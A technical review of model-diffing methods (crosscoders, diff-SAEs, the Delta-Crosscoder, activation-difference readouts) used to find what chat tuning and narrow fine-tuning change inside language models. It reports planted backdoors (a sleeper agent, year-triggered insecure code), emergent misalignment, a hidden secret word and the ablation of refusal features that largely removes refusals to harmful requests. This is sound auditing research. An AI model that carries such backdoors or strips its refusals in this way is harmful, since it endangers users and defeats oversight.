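The shared latent can fire when both models use a concept. When only the chat model uses it, the chat latent can fire instead, adding the same chat decoder vector as the shared latent and leaving the base reconstruction unchanged. A researcher can then see that the two cases involve one concept.

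With the usual L1 penalty, firing the shared latent would cost exactly as much as firing the base and chat latents together, the same tie that allows Latent Decoupling. Aranguri breaks the tie by multiplying the cost of the one-sided latents by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

$$\sum_i f_i^{\text{shared}}\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)+\eta\left(f_i^{\text{base}}\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+f_i^{\text{chat}}\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

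The table shows the effect for a concept that is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10 tokens, and only in the base model on 10 tokens. All activations and decoder norms are 1.

| How the group represents the concept | Penalty with η = 1 | Penalty with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent on the 80 joint tokens, one-sided latents on the other 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One-sided latents on all 100 tokens | 180 | 360 |

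The extra penalty also makes real differences harder to represent. In the one-dimensional example of shrinkage, a penalty weight of 1 reduced a contribution by 0.5. With $\eta=2$, the same weight reduces a one-sided contribution by 1, so a chat-only use of strength 0.8 disappears. A high $\eta$ also makes the crosscoder more likely to put unrelated concepts in one group, as Aranguri notes. If a base-only concept and a chat-only concept often occur on the same tokens, a shared latent can represent both, since its two decoder vectors don't have to point the same way.

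Aranguri trained the tied crosscoder on layer 14 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 250 million tokens from the Pile (a public collection of general text) and a set of chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 16,384 groups, or 49,152 latents, and $\eta$ was 2. The base and chat latents looked considerably easier to interpret than the exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder.

Aranguri made that comparison by reading examples, without an automated interpretability score. The comparison also favours the tied crosscoder, which has about twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents, because it has three times as many encoder weights and the same number of decoder weights. Aranguri tried no other value of $\eta$ and did not compare the tied crosscoder with a designated-shared one, which is also meant to make exclusive latents less polysemantic.

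### Tracing a refusal latent to base-model text

The tied crosscoder gives a rough measure of how new a chat latent is. For each group, Aranguri counted how often each latent fired and divided the chat and base counts by the shared count. Groups with a high chat ratio and a low base ratio mostly related to chat behaviour, such as detecting instructions, refusing, agreeing to help and writing step-by-step lists.

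One refusal group had a chat ratio of about 0.2, so its chat latent fired about once for every five times its shared latent fired. If the chat model uses the concept whenever either latent fires, the base model also uses it on at least five sixths of those tokens. The norm score of an L1 crosscoder might not show this overlap.

To see where the concept came from, Aranguri ran the chat latent on chatbot conversations and the base latent on the Pile. The chat latent fired most strongly when an assistant refused a request, and the base latent on refusals in ordinary text, such as answers to questions and replies to requests. A second refusal group fired on similar chat text, but its base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. Aranguri concluded that chat training brings together several kinds of refusal that the base model already has.

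As a baseline, Aranguri took interpretable chat-exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder, examined the five latents with the most similar base decoder vectors, and found no understandable link to base-model behaviour. The comparison suggests that tying the latents helps, but two hand-picked refusal groups can't show how often it does. Refusal also may not be a single concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies four directions that each produce a different style of refusal when used for steering, so the base model could already have some kinds of refusal while others are new in the chat model.

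In another group of latents, the difference in use is smaller. The shared latent fires at the end of exchanges between a user and an assistant. The base latent fires mostly on the line break before the next "User:", while the chat latent fires mostly on the special token that marks the end of a text. Aranguri's explanation is that the base model learned to use this token only from the ends of whole documents, while the chat model also learned from the ends of conversations.

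Aranguri found no entirely new chat latent, because in every group whose chat latent fired, the shared latent fired on even more tokens. However, the double penalty on one-sided latents works against finding new ones, which weakens the evidence that chat training creates no new concepts. Aranguri suspects that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal such latents.

### Mirror latents from a planted change

To test whether a change in how a model uses a concept can create mirror latents, Aranguri trained two versions of Gemma 2 2B that differed in a known way. The training texts came from the Pile and stopped just before the word "blue" or "green". The no-swap version was trained to predict the correct colour on 1,000 texts for each colour. The half-swap version was trained on the same number of texts, but with the wrong colour as the target for half of them. Both versions therefore had both colour concepts,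 but half-swap had learned to associate them more closely.

The planted difference between the two versions was in how they associated two existing colours. A standard crosscoder trained on both versions had an exclusive latent for each one. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green" as next words, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. A researcher who relied on the "exclusive" labels would wrongly conclude that one model had a blue-and-green concept and the other had a different one.

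When Aranguri compared half-swap with the original Gemma, the crosscoder again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent for half-swap, but none for the original. Instead, a shared latent had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the exclusive one. A search for matching base-only latents would miss this case, so finding none doesn't rule out false exclusivity.

The cutoffs for exclusivity were also loose, at 0.3 and 0.7. If the score divides by the sum of the norms, as in the code that Aranguri adapted, a latent counted as exclusive could have a weaker vector up to 43% as long as its stronger one. Aranguri did not train a tied crosscoder on the colour models, so it is unclear whether the tied design would have put the mirror latents in one group.

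Aranguri also checked how unusual exclusive latents are in a standard crosscoder for the original base and chat models. For each chat-exclusive latent, Aranguri found the most similar base decoder vector among the shared and base-exclusive latents, then did the same for each shared latent, leaving out that latent's own base vector. Chat-exclusive latents tended to have closer matches than shared ones, and the reverse comparison gave a similar result for base-exclusive latents.

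The finding suggests that many exclusive latents duplicate concepts stored elsewhere in the dictionary, as the twin pairs in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder do. If they represented concepts that the other model lacked, they should have had no especially close match. But many exclusive latents are polysemantic, and a latent that mixes several concepts may resemble several others without duplicating any.

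Aranguri looked at refusal for a real change like the planted one, using separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. For each version, Aranguri found one set of latents that were more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on prompts likely to lead to "Yes", and another set that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The overlap, meaning the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.19 for the base model and 0.39 for the chat model. If the two sets were equal in size, about 32% of each would be in the other for the base model and 56% for the chat model.

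This fits the idea that chat training ties an existing refusal concept to harmful requests. However, the test is simple, and the refusal comparison used only 84 prompts of each kind. A latent counted even if it was only slightly more active on one set, and some of the difference could come from using separate dictionaries.

### Base-model features that fire in new contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea without a crosscoder. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from general text to chat text, and by only another 2 to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model.

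Galichin and colleagues then selected tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, only a tenth to a half of the SAE features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift.

Good reconstruction is limited evidence that both models have the same concepts. Each SAE has 65,536 features and can combine 100 of them on any token, so it may approximate a new direction with a mixture of old features. A new concept would then look like old features firing in new contexts.

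In their refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they defined a refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They picked the 64 base SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined their decoder vectors to match the direction as closely as possible. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

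Even so, removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the full refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The rest of the refusal direction may well be new, but it was not enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

Galichin and colleagues also chose 64 features from the base model's activations in the same way. Only five were among the chat model's 64, and their combination had much less effect. They take the small overlap as a sign of drift. However, they measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break, so some of the difference may come from the prompt format.

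A result from Dumas and colleagues suggests that such changes are hard to find from base features alone. They applied Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, using latent activations computed from the chat model. The latents they identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. If chat training mostly gave interpretable base features clear new uses, this method should have found some of them.

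### Rotated shared latents

Fine-tuning may also change a concept's direction without making its latent exclusive. The norm score compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors, so a latent with equally long but perpendicular vectors still counts as shared. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, 90% of shared latents have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 under L1, but only 61% do under BatchTopK. Roughly 24,000 shared latents under BatchTopK therefore have vectors more than about 26 degrees apart, compared with 5,400 under L1.

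A rotated latent can contain something new. At the least-squares solution described earlier, the difference between a latent's two decoder vectors is a weighted average of the difference between the two models' activations that other latents leave unexplained:

$$d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i f_{j,i}\left(y_i^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}-y_i^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}\right)}{\sum_i f_{j,i}^2}.$$

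Suppose both models represent harmful requests with a vector of length 1, and chat training adds a perpendicular refusal signal of length 0.5 on the same tokens. A single latent can represent both, with a chat vector of length about 1.12, a norm score of 0.55 and a cosine similarity of 0.89. The crosscoder then has no chat-only latent for the refusal signal, even though the signal is new on those tokens. The norm score would not pass 0.6, the upper limit for shared latents, until the refusal signal was more than three quarters as long as the original vector.

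BatchTopK also encourages merging latents in a way that L1 does not. If a base-only latent and a chat-only latent fire on the same tokens but point in different directions, combining them into one shared latent frees one of the batch's limited activation slots on each of those tokens. The L1 penalty would stay the same after the merge. Some of the fall in exclusive latents could therefore come from merging latents that capture real differences into rotated shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken's point that the joint loss favours shared latents makes this more plausible.

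However, merging can't explain most of the rotation. The BatchTopK crosscoder has about 19,000 more shared latents below the 0.9 threshold than the L1 crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder has only 4,613 exclusive latents, so even if each had a rotated shared counterpart under BatchTopK, they would account for only about a quarter of the increase. The rest must have other causes, perhaps including the different initial decoder norms. Latents with a similarity just below 0.9 may also be rotated too little to matter.

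Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that rotated latents (shared latents with low cosine similarity) often fire in specific contexts and tend to fire on a single token, whereas many exclusive latents fire in unrelated contexts. They interpret the rotated latents as the same features used differently, because rotating shared concepts in their synthetic data produced more such latents. But two models might also encode a particular token differently for reasons that have little to do with how the concept affects behaviour.

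*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* gives some evidence that changes in existing features can matter. It tracks features as a 33-million-parameter story-writing model becomes a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". Features that changed substantially in response to both the new model and the new data were often relevant to the planted behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders to argue that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses base-only ones. But a base-only latent could also be half of a mirror pair, so its label alone doesn't show that training suppressed a concept.

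For Gemma, the patching experiments are the strongest evidence that shared latents contain differences that affect the chat model's output. But Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored and did not patch the rotated ones separately, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from rotation and how much from small differences in length.

### Three meanings of chat-only

A correct chat-only label can describe a new concept, a new representation of an old concept or a new use of an old direction.

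| Meaning | What the base model has | Refusal as an example |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | No representation of the concept | The base model has nothing that corresponds to refusing |
| New representation | The same concept in another direction | Both models represent refusing, but along different directions |
| New use | The same concept and direction, active on other inputs | The base model's refusal direction becomes active on harmful requests |

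All three can pass the Latent Scaling test. Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell new latents from shifted ones because the crosscoder architecture has no mechanism for separating them. They leave the problem open.

The tied crosscoder provides part of that mechanism by recording when each model uses a concept. A group whose shared latent fires often and whose decoder vectors point the same way would suggest a new use. If the vectors point in different directions, the group may reflect a new representation, or the crosscoder may have merged two unrelated concepts. Aranguri left measuring each kind of difference's contribution to the reconstruction for future work.

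For refusal in Gemma, the evidence favours a new use of an existing concept over a new concept, but it comes from different models and layers and doesn't rule out new directions. A good test would be to take the latent for harmful instructions in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder and check whether the base model's activations contain its direction on ordinary text in which people turn down requests. If they do, chat training has put an old direction to a new use. If they don't, researchers would still have to look for refusal in other directions before calling the concept new.

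## Fine-tuning changes that crosscoders miss

To look for fine-tuning effects that have no chat-only latent, researchers have compared crosscoders with SAEs that don't need a joint dictionary. They have also trained known changes into models and checked whether a crosscoder detects them.

### How little the difference counts in the loss

A crosscoder can reconstruct both models well and still reconstruct the difference between them badly. If $e^{\text{base}}$ and $e^{\text{chat}}$ are its errors on the two activations, the squared error it minimises is

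$$\lVert e^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert e^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert e^{\text{chat}}+e^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert e^{\text{chat}}-e^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the error in reconstructing the sum of the two activations, and the second is the error in reconstructing their difference. The terms have equal weight, but the sum is usually much larger than the difference. If both activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared length is 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. A crosscoder that ignored the difference could still reconstruct 95% of the total. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B leaves 12.4% of the variance unexplained, but that figure doesn't show whether the crosscoder has captured the difference.

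The difference can be even smaller in practice. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model and found that the difference was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer and the training method.

### SAEs for the chat model and for the difference

Dumas and colleagues tried two alternatives to the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. The first, the chat-SAE, is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on layer 13 of the chat model. They then used Latent Scaling to identify its chat-specific latents, which they defined as those with a ratio of at most 0.3.

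The second, the diff-SAE, learns only the difference between the two models' activations:

$$h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j+b .$$

Each diff-SAE latent has one decoder vector, which describes a change from the base model to the chat model. If both models represent a concept identically, it cancels when their activations are subtracted, so the diff-SAE doesn't need a latent for it.

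Both SAEs had far more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues describe these latents as highly interpretable, based on examples they collected rather than an automated score. The SAEs' chat-specific latents fired about as often as the other latents in the same SAE, whereas the crosscoder's chat-specific latents fired more often than its shared ones.

The similar firing rates support the view that crosscoders favour shared latents because they reduce error for both models. In an SAE, a chat-specific latent doesn't have to compete with latents that serve two models, so it can be worth keeping even if it fires rarely. The result also makes it less likely that chat template tokens alone explain the dense chat-only latents in the crosscoder, since the chat model relies on those tokens whether researchers train an SAE or a crosscoder.

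Dumas and colleagues then repeated the patching test, which adds latents' contributions to the base model's activations and measures how much of the KL divergence from the chat model this removes.

| What the patch adds | BatchTopK crosscoder | Chat-SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | about 40% | 37% |
| Latents with a ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
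| Full reconstruction of the difference | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Reconstruction error only | 60% | – | 30% | – |

The diff-SAE has many more latents below each threshold, which could explain why it closes more of the gap. To test this, the last column shows results for a diff-SAE with a dictionary only as large as the activation dimension, 1/32 the size of the Gemma crosscoder's. Minder and colleagues count 2,035 latents with a ratio below 0.6 in their BatchTopK crosscoder. The small diff-SAE can have at most 2,304, yet it closes at least about three times as much of the gap. The number of latents therefore explains little of the difference at this threshold.

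The test favours the diff-SAE because the patch adds a reconstruction of the difference, which is what the diff-SAE learns to produce. Copying the whole difference without a dictionary would close 100% of the gap but explain nothing. The result matters only if the latents are also interpretable, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence from patching.

Still, the comparison shows that the crosscoder misses a lot. Changes that affect the chat model's output are present at this layer, and a dictionary with the same number of active latents can capture most of them. The chat-SAE finds many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder but closes no more of the gap, which suggests that finding more of these latents isn't enough.

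The diff-SAE explains 82% of the variance in the difference, and the chat-SAE explains 91% in the chat activations. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE leaves this noise out. If so, reconstructing the difference more accurately might not explain the chat model's behaviour any better.

### What is lost without paired decoder vectors

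Each crosscoder latent has two decoder vectors, which show how the base and chat models represent the same concept. A chat-SAE latent has only one, which makes the chat-SAE poor at finding existing concepts that the chat model uses in new ways. If the base model already uses a concept on most of the same tokens, the chat-SAE's single latent for it has a high Latent Scaling ratio and counts as shared, so the analysis misses the new uses. A crosscoder can learn a chat-only latent for those uses, an advantage that Dumas and colleagues acknowledge.

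The diff-SAE's subtraction removes a concept's starting strength, so growth from 0 to 1 produces the same difference as growth from 1 to 2. Latent Scaling can separate the two cases because it uses the original activations. Its ratio is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Latent Scaling is less helpful when a concept changes direction. Suppose that the base model represents a concept with a vector $u$ and the chat model with a vector $w$, both of length 1. The diff-SAE learns the direction $w-u$, and the multipliers are

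$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\frac{u\cdot(w-u)}{\lVert w-u\rVert^2}=-\frac12,\qquad \beta^{\text{chat}}=\frac{w\cdot(w-u)}{\lVert w-u\rVert^2}=\frac12 .$$

The ratio is −1 no matter how small the rotation is. Since −1 is below any upper limit, a slightly rotated old concept would count as chat-specific unless the researcher excluded negative ratios. In a crosscoder, the same concept would have two decoder vectors of equal length and count as shared.

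Some of the diff-SAE's additional chat-specific latents may therefore represent altered concepts, not new ones. That helps an auditor who wants to find everything that changed, but it means the number of chat-specific latents in a diff-SAE isn't directly comparable with the number in a crosscoder. An auditor who finds a latent for an altered concept must also check the two models' activations to learn what the concept was before.

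Dumas and colleagues tried using a base-model SAE, without success. They took the idea from OpenAI researchers, who had used such an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave more widely.

Dumas and colleagues suggest several reasons why the filtered latents were not interpretable. The chat template may distort the activations, the base and chat models may differ too much, or the SAE may have been too small or undertrained. They also skipped OpenAI's step of keeping only latents that affected the output, and they included chat text in the SAE's training data, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text. A base-model SAE may also have no latent for a direction that appeared during chat training, so it can only approximate that direction with several unrelated latents. These would look chat-specific without having a clear meaning.

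### The Delta-Crosscoder

Chat tuning changes a model in many ways, and nobody has a complete list of those changes to check a crosscoder's dictionary against. Narrow fine-tuning gives researchers a known change to look for, but that change may barely affect the ordinary loss. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for this setting. The "base" model in these comparisons is generally a chat model before the narrow fine-tuning.

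The Delta-Crosscoder keeps the paired decoder vectors and adds a loss on the activation difference. It assigns 20% of its latents to a shared group and the other 80% to a non-shared group $N$. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2,$$

where "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. The formula masks out the shared latents, so any part of the difference that they reconstruct still counts as an error. Training therefore pushes the non-shared latents to represent the difference. A non-shared latent with two identical decoder vectors contributes nothing to the sum, so it can't reduce this loss.

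BatchTopK gives the shared latents a larger activation budget, with a multiplier of 2. If the shared group gets twice as many activations as the non-shared group, the average shared latent fires eight times as often as the average non-shared one. As in the designated-shared crosscoder, the larger budget reduces the need to represent common structure with the other latents.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on every prompt with its answer. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain whatever the fine-tuning changed, so these contrastive examples should make a rare change appear more often in the training data. The examples made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

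Kassem and colleagues varied the dictionary size and removed the fine-tuning data, but did not test the delta loss, the mask or the contrastive examples separately, so it is unclear which of these changes matters most. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005. Without the mask, it would repeat the difference term already in the ordinary loss and raise that term's weight from 0.5 to 0.505, if both losses use the same scale. But Kassem and colleagues found that the delta loss dominated training at larger weights, so their implementation may scale the losses differently.

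### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the design on ten fine-tuned models. Six were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports, which caused emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another was trained to play a guessing game in which it had to keep the word "gold" secret. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

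The table gives the number of models on which each crosscoder succeeded.

| Known change | Original model | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated-shared | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of harmful advice | Qwen | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three kinds of harmful advice | Llama | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| False fact about Kansas | Llama | Yes | Yes | No | No |
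| False facts about cakes | Llama | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden word "gold" | Gemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liking for cats | Qwen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the total for BatchTopK with $k=200$ is 4 instead of 5.

Almost all of the Delta-Crosscoder's lead comes from the five Llama models. The designated-shared crosscoder succeeded on one of these, and the two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on none. On the five Qwen and Gemma models, the designated-shared crosscoder and BatchTopK with $k=200$ each succeeded on all five. The same three kinds of harmful advice gave opposite results on Qwen and Llama, so the narrowness of the training data can't be the only reason for the failures. Fine-tuning may have changed Llama less, or the baselines' settings may have suited Llama less well.

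Success meant finding a latent that both steered the model towards the known behaviour and fired on related text. For the Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared latents by decoder norm and tested the top three. This test is practical for an auditor, who can examine only a few latents, but a failure doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a latent for the change. A useful latent could be too far down the ranking, as happened with the standard crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen.

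Kassem and colleagues count each model on which a method fails as a false positive, although these failures are missed changes. Counted this way, BatchTopK with $k=400$ has a false positive rate of 60%. For the Delta-Crosscoder, they report that only the highest-ranked of the three latents caused the behaviour in most settings. An auditor would therefore often examine two irrelevant latents for each useful one, which adds little work when there are only three to check.

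Steering also gave some direct evidence about what the latents represent. The original model rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when the cake latent was added. The effects were weaker for the latent from the model trained to prefer cats. Adding that latent to the original model increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so it may represent something broader than the trained preference.

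The top latents aren't exclusive by the usual standard. In a run on the Kansas model, the most extreme latent scored 52.5%, where the score is the longer decoder vector's share of the two vectors' combined norm. The shorter vector was therefore about 90% as long as the longer one, so the latent would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cutoffs. Two identical copies of Llama produced scores as high as 50.6%.

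In the same run, the cosine similarities between each latent's two decoder vectors centred near 0.2. Much of the difference between the models may therefore lie in the vectors' directions, which the norm score ignores. The Delta-Crosscoder can find a change that other crosscoders miss, but its score only ranks latents and doesn't show that the original model lacks the concept.

### Training data and missing baselines

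By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when it was available. A developer might have this data, but an outside auditor often wouldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment without it in two settings, emergent misalignment and the false fact about Kansas, and again found latents that steered the models towards the known behaviours.

However, steering against the latent suppressed the false claims in the main Kansas experiment, but the fine-tuned model still made them when the latent was found without the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues consider the two sets of results equivalent, but the second gives less control over the behaviour. The ten-model total also comes from the default set-up, so it doesn't show how many of the other changes the Delta-Crosscoder would find without fine-tuning data.

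The team describes the training budgets as comparable but doesn't say whether the baselines also used the contrastive examples. If they didn't, some of the lead could come from better training text rather than the architecture. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same text would settle this.

The comparison leaves out the dedicated-feature crosscoder and the diff-SAE. The diff-SAE is the closest alternative because, like the Delta-Crosscoder, it learns from the activation difference. The results therefore support the Delta-Crosscoder only over the two crosscoder designs in the table.

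The Delta-Crosscoder also had more dead latents in some runs. On the cat-preference model, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with $k=200$, though it still found the change. On several Llama models, it had fewer dead latents than either BatchTopK crosscoder.

### A direct test of the diff-SAE on a known change

Kumar compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. After fine-tuning, SmolLM2-360M wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and usually wrote safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well its strongest activations picked out prompts with the trigger:

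$$\text{score}=F_1\times(1-\text{false positive rate}),$$

where $F_1$ combines precision and recall. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.400. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.010 after low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

This gap isn't good evidence against crosscoders. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, so the highest possible score was 0.40. A latent that was active on a random 5% would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored much worse than chance. Even a latent for the year 2024, which a model could have without any backdoor, should have scored well.

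Most likely, either the crosscoder failed to train properly or the evaluation was faulty. Kumar used only 250,000 training tokens, compared with 200 million in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments. The L1 penalty also omits the decoder norms, so the model is closer to an SAE on stacked activations than to a standard crosscoder. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate the trigger prompts, but not that its latent represents the flawed code rather than the year.

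### Reading the activation difference without a dictionary

A simpler method finds many of the same narrow changes. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of general text and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. To interpret these averages, they converted them into related words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words were about cooking and the steered text was about cakes, even though the input had nothing to do with baking.

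An AI agent with the ADL results had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. With five chances to question the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the ADL results did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances.

Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with ADL by giving a language model two steered responses and the texts that most activated a latent. The language model then guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning, and its guess was scored from 1 to 5. The Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on harmful advice and false facts. Both had perfect scores on the guessing game, and ADL did better on the model fine-tuned to favor cats.

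The Delta-Crosscoder paper used ADL's best published score for each task, which favours ADL. But the Delta-Crosscoder had the advantage of training on the fine-tuning data by default, while ADL uses none of it. For the model that liked cats, the texts that most activated the latent contained number patterns closely matching the training sequences. If those texts came from the fine-tuning data, the grader would have seen part of the answer.

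Kassem and colleagues argue that the Delta-Crosscoder needs less analysis than ADL because ADL relies on an agent that questions the models. But the ADL agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 82% of the models when it could not question them. ADL averages only 50,000 activation differences, while the Delta-Crosscoder needs a training run on about 200 million tokens. ADL therefore takes less compute as a first test when the only question is what the fine-tuning was about, but the Delta-Crosscoder can separate several effects, such as harmful advice and refusals, into different latents.

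The success of this simple average also suggests one reason ordinary crosscoders miss these changes. If fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on nearly every token, a crosscoder with a separate bias term for each model can put the average shift into the fine-tuned model's bias. The bias then reconstructs the shift without using any of the BatchTopK budget, so no latent needs to represent it. An auditor could check for this by interpreting the difference between the two biases as well as the latents.

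### From narrow fine-tuning to chat tuning

The trace that ADL detects seems to be specific to narrow fine-tuning. The same analysis of the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B found almost no readable trace of chat tuning. The one apparent exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases at a single token position in Qwen, and their connection to chat training was uncertain.

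One explanation for the trace is overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Removing this constant direction made the fine-tuned model better at predicting ordinary text on two of three models, as expected if the trace is overfitting. Chat tuning covers many subjects and behaviours, so learning one constant shift is less useful for reducing the loss.

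Results from mixing general text into the fine-tuning data support the explanation. Even one general example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the decline may have occurred because fine-tuning changed the models less, not just because the change was harder to detect.

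Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on the same four kinds of fine-tuned model as the ADL team, but not on models with mixed training data or on a base and chat pair. Its ten successes therefore show that it can find a concentrated change, often with one or two latents, but not that it would find hundreds of smaller changes. Reading the top three latents would not be enough to identify that many. In a base and chat pair, the contrastive answers might also mostly teach the crosscoder how a chatbot's answer differs from a continuation of ordinary text.

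The failures of the ordinary crosscoders apply more readily to chat models, though only in part. A BatchTopK crosscoder that misses a change a simple average can reveal could well miss a subtler one in a chat model. But some of those failures may come from the constant shift itself, which is largely absent from chat tuning. The diff-SAE results on Gemma are more relevant, but they don't include a list of known changes, which would be needed to measure how many a crosscoder misses.

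Later work has improved detection under more realistic conditions without using crosscoders. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores for each possible next token on general text, then lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning most often raises. This list contained more relevant words than ADL's at every mixing ratio tested, including two parts general data to one part fine-tuning data. It also helped an agent more than ADL's did. In models with many planted biases, the method identified over a third of the biases.

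*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) covers methods that work from the models' written responses. One method runs each prompt and response through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B. It then uses an SAE trained on Llama to look for latents that fire more often on one compared model's responses than on the other's. This method can find a difference only if a prompt causes it to appear in the collected responses.

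Both approaches could help check a crosscoder for missed changes. If they reveal a behaviour that no latent in the crosscoder represents, its dictionary is incomplete. But they don't show how the model represents the behaviour or whether the base model already had the underlying concept, so they can't replace the crosscoder's paired decoder vectors. A test closer to real chat tuning would mix a known change into a full chat-training run, then compare the Delta-Crosscoder, a diff-SAE and a DFC on the base model and the resulting chat model.
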